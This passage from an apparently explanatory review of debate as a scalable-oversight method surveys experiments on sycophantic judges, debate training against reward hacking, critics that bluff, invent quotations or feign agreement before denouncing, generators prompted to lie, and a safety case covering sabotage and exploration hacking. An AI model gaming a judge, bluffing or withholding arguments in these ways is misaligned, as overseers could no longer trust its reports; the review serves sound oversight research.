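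Agarwal and Khanna plot the weighted rate by topic, question type and length, but give no overall figure for how often the judges chose the false answer. They report that the judges did so often enough, and with enough confidence, to cause concern. Most models had their lowest weighted rate at limits of 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. The judges' confidence was usually lower when they were wrong, though Phi-4's remained fairly high.

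Agarwal and Khanna's experiment doesn't show that confidence caused the judges' mistakes, because it had no condition in which the true answer was confident and the false one calm, or in which both had the same tone. The judges may also have believed the misconceptions already, since TruthfulQA collects falsehoods that models tend to repeat. In Hao and colleagues' peer experiment, a plausible false argument made a wrong answer much more persuasive, but insistence alone had little effect. Agarwal and Khanna gave the defender of the falsehood both a confident tone and the freedom to argue, while barring its opponent from persuading anyone.

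In a judged debate, an honest debater could at least rebut its opponent. Swapping the debaters' tones, then adding one reply from each side, would show how much of the effect comes from confidence and how much a rebuttal removes. This also matters for training, because rewarding a debater for winning gives it an incentive to bluff if the judge defers to confidence.

### Adding a judge to a peer debate

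*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares failures by debaters with failures by judges. It defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's job in the debate. Debaters are supposed to keep an accurate position when others disagree, but a sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to match its peers. A sycophantic judge repeats a polished or confident answer despite its errors, instead of assessing the answers independently.

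They ran the peer-debate procedure of Du and colleagues for five rounds in groups of two or three debaters, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. In a second version, a Qwen3-32B judge read the discussion and picked one of the debaters' answers. The debaters received the same instructions in both versions and had no assigned sides, and the judge was no weaker than the Qwen debaters. Even the version with a judge is therefore closer to peer debate than to the 2018 proposal.

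Yao and colleagues used three measures. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of questions that do not end in the correct answer, among those on which the group is initially divided and at least one member is right. The negative agreement rate measures how often a debater abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. Finally, GPT-5-mini gave each agent a sycophancy score from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure repetition.

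The next table gives accuracy and collapse rates in per cent, without a judge and then with one.

| Group | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro collapse | CommonSenseQA accuracy | CommonSenseQA collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.6 → 71.1 | 62.7 → 45.8 | 83.6 → 86.7 | 81.7 → 41.3 |
| Two Llama | 62.0 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 36.8 | 83.7 → 85.3 | 86.4 → 41.2 |
| One of each | 65.8 → 72.3 | 55.3 → 41.6 | 81.0 → 86.5 | 80.4 → 35.5 |
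| Three Qwen | 72.1 → 72.8 | 31.7 → 36.4 | 85.6 → 86.1 | 43.4 → 50.0 |
| Three Llama | 65.2 → 66.3 | 36.6 → 31.3 | 84.5 → 85.4 | 49.4 → 38.9 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0 → 74.2 | 27.5 → 36.8 | 85.9 → 86.7 | 43.3 → 59.1 |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 70.4 → 72.3 | 33.3 → 51.3 | 84.9 → 86.4 | 51.6 → 50.0 |

Adding a judge raised accuracy in every group, by 1.6 to 6.5 points with two debaters and by 0.5 to 1.9 points with three. The collapse rate for pairs fell sharply, but partly because of how collapses are counted. Without a judge, any disagreement that lasts to the end counts as a collapse, whereas a judge always has to choose an answer. If two debaters start out divided and one is right, picking one of their answers at random would fail half the time. The judge failed 35.5 to 45.8 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

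In five of the eight comparisons with three debaters, the collapse rate was higher with a judge even though accuracy was also higher. The two rates probably don't cover the same disagreements, so comparing them is a poor way to decide whether judges or debaters are more sycophantic.

In these experiments, debates without a judge typically fail because the debaters settle on a wrong answer or never agree, while debates with a judge typically fail because the judge endorses the wrong debater. Across the CommonSenseQA settings, debaters with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers much more often (a correlation of 0.90). The correlation between a judge's sycophancy score and its collapse rate was weaker (0.64). Some of the correlation for debaters comes from the scoring method, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that change their answers to match others. The judge's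 score also depends on its explanation, which it was instructed to keep brief, so a judge that reasons well could look sycophantic because it writes little.

Yao and colleagues also tried to control sycophancy with eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. They tested these on debaters in groups without a judge. The lowest-scoring combinations were usually the most agreeable. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points. On CommonSenseQA, even the best pairs scored below the 85.5 per cent that Qwen reached alone.

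When Yao and colleagues gave the same range of personalities to the judge, accuracy hardly changed, staying at around 86 to 87 per cent on CommonSenseQA. They conclude that a judge's sycophancy level has little effect and that any moderate setting will do. But accuracy may have held steady because the debaters mostly agreed after five rounds, which left the judge little to decide. The instructions may also have changed how agreeable the judge sounded without changing how it reached its verdict. Elasky and colleagues explicitly told their gpt-oss judge to verify every solution independently, but it rarely did so once a critic had spoken.

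## What training to win does to concession and false argument

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. The 2018 proposal includes this training, and a debater that concedes a case it could have won loses reward. If conformity is left over from earlier training, enough debate training might remove it, and results from models without debate training would be a poor guide to the proposal.

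This is a good reply, but it is a prediction that needs testing. The reward also depends on the verdict, not the truth, so training discourages truthful concessions as much as mistaken ones and reinforces false arguments whenever the judge believes them. Only a few groups have trained debaters and recorded what happened.

### A solver and a critic with opposite rewards

In the most informative experiment so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human raters of RLHF. The judge here was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout and could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below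 that level and soon passed it.

The trained model plays two roles, using the same weights but different prompts. The generator writes a solution, and the critic reads it and writes a short critique. Each can reason privately before writing. The judge reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the fraction of votes that favour the solution, and the critic's is the remainder, so six favourable votes give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The generator can choose its answer, but the critic always gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution.

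The baseline has no critic, so the judge reads only the solution. A third version replaces the judge with an answer key, to show roughly how much the model could learn from perfect rewards. In the other two versions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

### How well the judge held up

Reward hacking means raising a reward by exploiting errors in how it is calculated. When a judge supplies the reward, this amounts to judge hacking, and the judge's verdicts have less and less to do with whether solutions are correct. Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

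MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a guessing judge has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those but also 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 75 per cent of the time, yet its MCC is only 0.19. If it accepted only 5 of the wrong ones, its MCC would be 0.73.

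In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. It had learned to fill its solutions with text aimed at the judge rather than the problem, and one such trick appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written reasons shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

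Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6 per cent in the baseline, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with the answer key. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the answer key, though the gain of 2.1 points is small. The researchers estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline, but admit that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

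The lasting accuracy is more important in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. But some of this durability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. A baseline slowed by the same amount would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

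One baseline transcript shows how a critic might have helped. In the problem, nine letters reach a secretary one at a time during the day, and she always types the one on top of the pile. At lunch she mentions that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The generator noted that any subset of the first seven letters could remain, counted 2^7 = 128 subsets, and assumed that letter 9 would come next every time. But letter 9 might already be typed, or might arrive after some of the others are done, and the correct total is 704. The judge repeated the generator's steps, including the assumption about letter 9, and approved the answer.

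In one debate transcript, the generator tried to find the minimum of an expression using a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. The critic pointed out that no permitted values could reach the supposed minimum, and the judge ruled against the solution.

### Concessions disappear, including truthful ones

Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, even though its default prompt called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. Critics given an alternative prompt, which told them never to suggest that a solution was correct, ended up behaving the same way.

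The reward explains this, because the critic never gets a higher reward by conceding than by objecting, however weak the objection. If the critic finds nothing wrong with a correct solution and confirms it, all eight votes will probably go to the generator, and the critic gets nothing. If it instead raises a doubtful objection that wins one vote, it gets 0.125.

Training can almost eliminate a debater's readiness to agree, so the reply to the conformity worry looks right in that respect. But the evidence is a partly automated reading of transcripts, which gives no concession rates and doesn't separate concessions to correct solutions from concessions to wrong ones. The early critics were also instructed to confirm correct work, so they may have agreed because of that instruction and not because of conformity. The experiment shows that the reward overrides an instruction to agree with correct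 work. It probably also overrides a tendency to agree with incorrect work, but nobody measured that directly.

The truthful concessions would have been useful to a supervisor. Once the critic objects to nearly everything, an objection alone is no longer evidence of a flaw, and the supervisor can learn only from its content. The judge's instructions allowed for this with a warning that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions.

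Training to win may still be worthwhile even if it removes these concessions. In the invented example from earlier, removing all concessions would lower accuracy by 2 points if the dishonest debater made most of them and raise it by 18 points if the honest debater did. These figures hold only if training doesn't change how accurately the judge decides debates without concessions. It might, because a critic that never concedes has to write something else instead.

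The trained critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or left unjustified, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure. After training, a developer keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, whose job is to argue as strongly as possible, regardless of the truth. They also write that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. A critic that politely agreed would break that condition, as would two debaters that colluded.

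This is less ambitious than the original proposal, where the goal was for both debaters to tell the truth. Here the critic has no truthful way to win against a correct solution, so it can win only if the judge makes a mistake.

### Instructions to lie

Training also made the generator stop following a prompt to lie. Kenton and colleagues instructed it to hide a subtle mistake in its solution, reach a wrong final answer and convince the judge that the answer was right. At first it complied, though often clumsily, and its solution sometimes revealed that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later in training, it solved the problems as well as a generator with the normal prompt.

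The researchers suggest that giving a correct solution was the easier way to win. If so, this supports the idea that falsehoods are hard to defend. But it isn't much evidence for debate in particular, because the same thing happened in the baseline, where no opponent could refute the lie. There, the generator first learned to ignore the prompt and only then began to exploit the judge.

A prompt is also a mild test, because a model whose earlier training had given it a reason to deceive might not stop deceiving so easily. Still, the experiment suggests that willingness to lie is not enough on its own to help a debater when the judge can follow the mathematics and the debater can find the true answer.

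### Critics that bluff before a weak judge

The results were worse when the judge was less able to check arguments. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the critic's objections were valid, they usually concerned copying errors. Elasky and colleagues had concluded that debate helps when the judge treats a critic's view as a claim to verify, but this judge could verify little.

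With the weakened judge, debate still did better than the baseline in both accuracy and the stability of the judge's MCC. Letting the generator reply to the critique helped further, bringing accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The generator's replies had flaws too, matching the critic's emphatic tone and accusing it of bad faith. But the judge now focused more on the mathematical details, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to compare. With the normal judge, the extra turn showed no benefit in preliminary experiments.

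An untrained debater that yields to its opponent would waste the extra turn, in which the generator replies to the critique. The generator was prompted to argue as hard as it could against the critique, and both its turns earned the same reward, so it had an incentive to defend its solution. But the instruction also applied when the solution was wrong, so the extra turn helps the judge reach the truth only if correct replies inform it more than wrong ones.

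Some critics were prompted to mislead the judge by attacking correct solutions and endorsing wrong ones. With the weakened judge, training did not stop these critics from inventing errors, and the invented errors made the judge's verdicts less reliable. Generators trained against them still became about as accurate as other generators. A lying critic apparently doesn't have to ruin what the generator learns, as long as correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones.

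### Why it is hard to teach a critic to convince

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training. To find out whether it could have done better, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the answer key on solutions from a fixed model. In one experiment, the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether that was to accept or reject the solution. This reward encourages truthful concessions, because a critic that endorses a correct solution benefits when the judge accepts it, but the critic improved slowly.

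So the model could learn to recognise many of the errors but had trouble getting the judge to act on them. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have kept its first impression, which would fit Carro and colleagues' finding that debates did little to correct most of their model judges. Conformity would be the opposite problem, with the judge changing its answer too easily. The same judge may accept a confident false claim and still resist a mildly worded correction, in which case training the honest critic to be more persistent would not be enough.

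The obvious way to restore truthful concessions would be to reward correct verdicts, but that requires known answers, and debate is meant for questions without them. The researchers also tried letting debates end in a draw, which might have let the critic admit defeat without taking a full loss. In preliminary experiments, this did no better than the baseline.

### When the critic learns to win every time

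All of these debate results depended on a word limit. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for the critique and reduced the reward of critics that exceeded them. In preliminary experiments without a limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy then collapsed.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. A word limit is a crude restriction, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Even at that limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

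They compare their results with a similar project from 2026, described in a forum post, that also trained a generator and a critic together before a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version that gave the critic a second speech, the critic learned to agree with the solution first, then denounce it when the generator could no longer reply. Training to win had turned concession into a tactic, so a judge would have been wrong to take the critic's early agreement as sincere.

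The generator could still improve as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, because training compares its solutions with one another. Suppose a hostile critic gets the judge to reject 80 per cent of correct solutions and 95 per cent of wrong ones. A correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one.

The two projects differed in several ways that could explain why only one kept its judge reliable. The forum project used Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of its problems, and restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems, more capable models and much shorter critiques. Critique length may matter most, since the team's own critic came to dominate when they removed the length limit. The forum post reports a single random seed for its main runs, so the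 comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Does the critic need training at all?

In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. The scalable oversight team at the research group Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026. They imitated training with best-of-n selection, which samples many answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that scores highest. This takes much less compute than training and lets researchers optimize one player at a time.

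For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some experiments, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated from each exchange the probability that the solution was correct. An optimised critic used the critiques that lowered this probability most, and an optimised proposer chose the solution that still had the highest probability after the critic's critiques. The 28 questions came from three sources and covered programming, formal proofs and ARC puzzles.

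Choosing the solution the judge liked best, without a critic, lowered accuracy on the programming questions but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming questions and the proofs. Adding a reply helped on the programming questions and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Optimising the critic made no detectable difference on average in any of the three tasks, though there were too few questions to rule out a small effect in either direction.

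One likely reason for the conflict is that best-of-n selection is weak compared with training. The baseline generator in the DeepMind experiment learned a trick on one question and used it on the next. Best-of-n selection can't do this because it picks the best answer to each question separately. A critic that adapts might help only against a generator that can learn this way.

The prompts may also have mattered. Arcadia Alignment forbade the critic and the proposer to concede, whereas DeepMind's default prompt invited the critic to confirm correct solutions. If much of the benefit of training a critic is that it stops agreeing, a ban on conceding would provide that benefit before training and leave less for training to add. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by giving a frozen critic both prompts.

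One example shows what optimising a critic selects for. A program was supposed to compute how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, it gave 6. The correct answer is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and each later pair of moves has an even chance of reaching the other, which takes four more moves on average. One critique tested this case, miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the program had passed by accident. The judge still thought the program more likely right than wrong. Another critique tested the same case, miscalculated the answer as 4 and said the program was wrong. The judge's probability that the program was correct fell to zero. The second critique won with a genuine counterexample but wrong arithmetic, and the judge apparently didn't notice the mistake.

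### Earlier training with assigned sides

Before these experiments, researchers had trained debaters only on the hidden-text task. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that the one previous attempt to train debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, did not make judges significantly more accurate. They assigned each copy of Llama 3 8B an answer to a question about a story that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training favoured the one that made the judge more confident in the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

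Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

The fully trained debater beat its initial version in 82.5 per cent of debates. When two copies of the trained debater debated each other, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than with the initial version. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain. Arnesen and colleagues compared four formats to find out what caused this difference.

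| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Only the last format let each side answer the other, and it added just 2 points. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, were as accurate as two-round debates. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from showing the judge the case for both answers. This is reassuring about conformity in a narrow sense, because a debater that failed to rebut its opponent would have reduced the judge's accuracy only slightly. But it also means the experiment hardly tested refutation, the skill the proposal depends on.

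Training changed how the models argued. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as the initial one, while the trained consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself. Debaters' win rates under the original judge and a different judge, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Consultants therefore seem to have learned arguments that were more specific to one judge than the debaters' arguments were.

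### What the safety case needs from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on such training. It considers a system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The argument has four parts. Training must bring the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by any change of strategy. The system must rarely be wrong at that equilibrium. Continued training must keep errors rare during deployment, and the few that remain must not be enough to cause a disaster.

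The DeepMind experiment offers some evidence on the first part. Kenton and colleagues had generators and critics from slightly earlier and later stages of training play each other. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training steps and the generator after about 40 per cent. There were no clear signs of the two cycling through the same strategies, which Irving and colleagues had feared. This stability shows that training had settled, but there could still be a better strategy that neither player had tried.

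The sketch calls one version of this problem exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce. For instance, it might withhold a good counterargument to hide it from people. A debater that yields out of conformity also withholds counterarguments, but not in order to hide them. The sketch calls for evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward, which would cover both cases, but nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic did learn that objecting was rewarded, so conformity did not stop it from exploring at least that far.

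The results fit less well with the sketch's requirement that both debaters be honest at equilibrium. The trained critics quibbled, and bluffed when the judge was weak, because their reward favoured it. The sketch is meant for a different protocol, prover-estimator debate, where agreeing with a true claim is part of playing well. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* describes the first attempt to train language models on that protocol with reinforcement learning.

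Even the best debate run in the DeepMind experiment left a quarter of the answers wrong. The sketch counts any wrong answer as dishonest and requires such errors to be rare. Most of these errors probably came from limits of ability, since training with the answer key left 23 per cent wrong, but a developer would still have to deal with them.

Training experiments have barely tested the further assumptions that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments and that small errors in sub-claims don't change the conclusion. A 150-word critique of one solution leaves little room for an argument with a hidden flaw. The experiments also stopped before deployment, so they can't show whether continued training would keep a system accurate.

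The results cast the most doubt on the assumption that the judge's systematic errors stay small. Every generator trained against the judge alone learned to exploit those errors. This happened faster when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems. Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge is much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill has to be learned more or less problem by problem. A word limit removed one such weakness, but it is unclear how many others a more capable critic would find.
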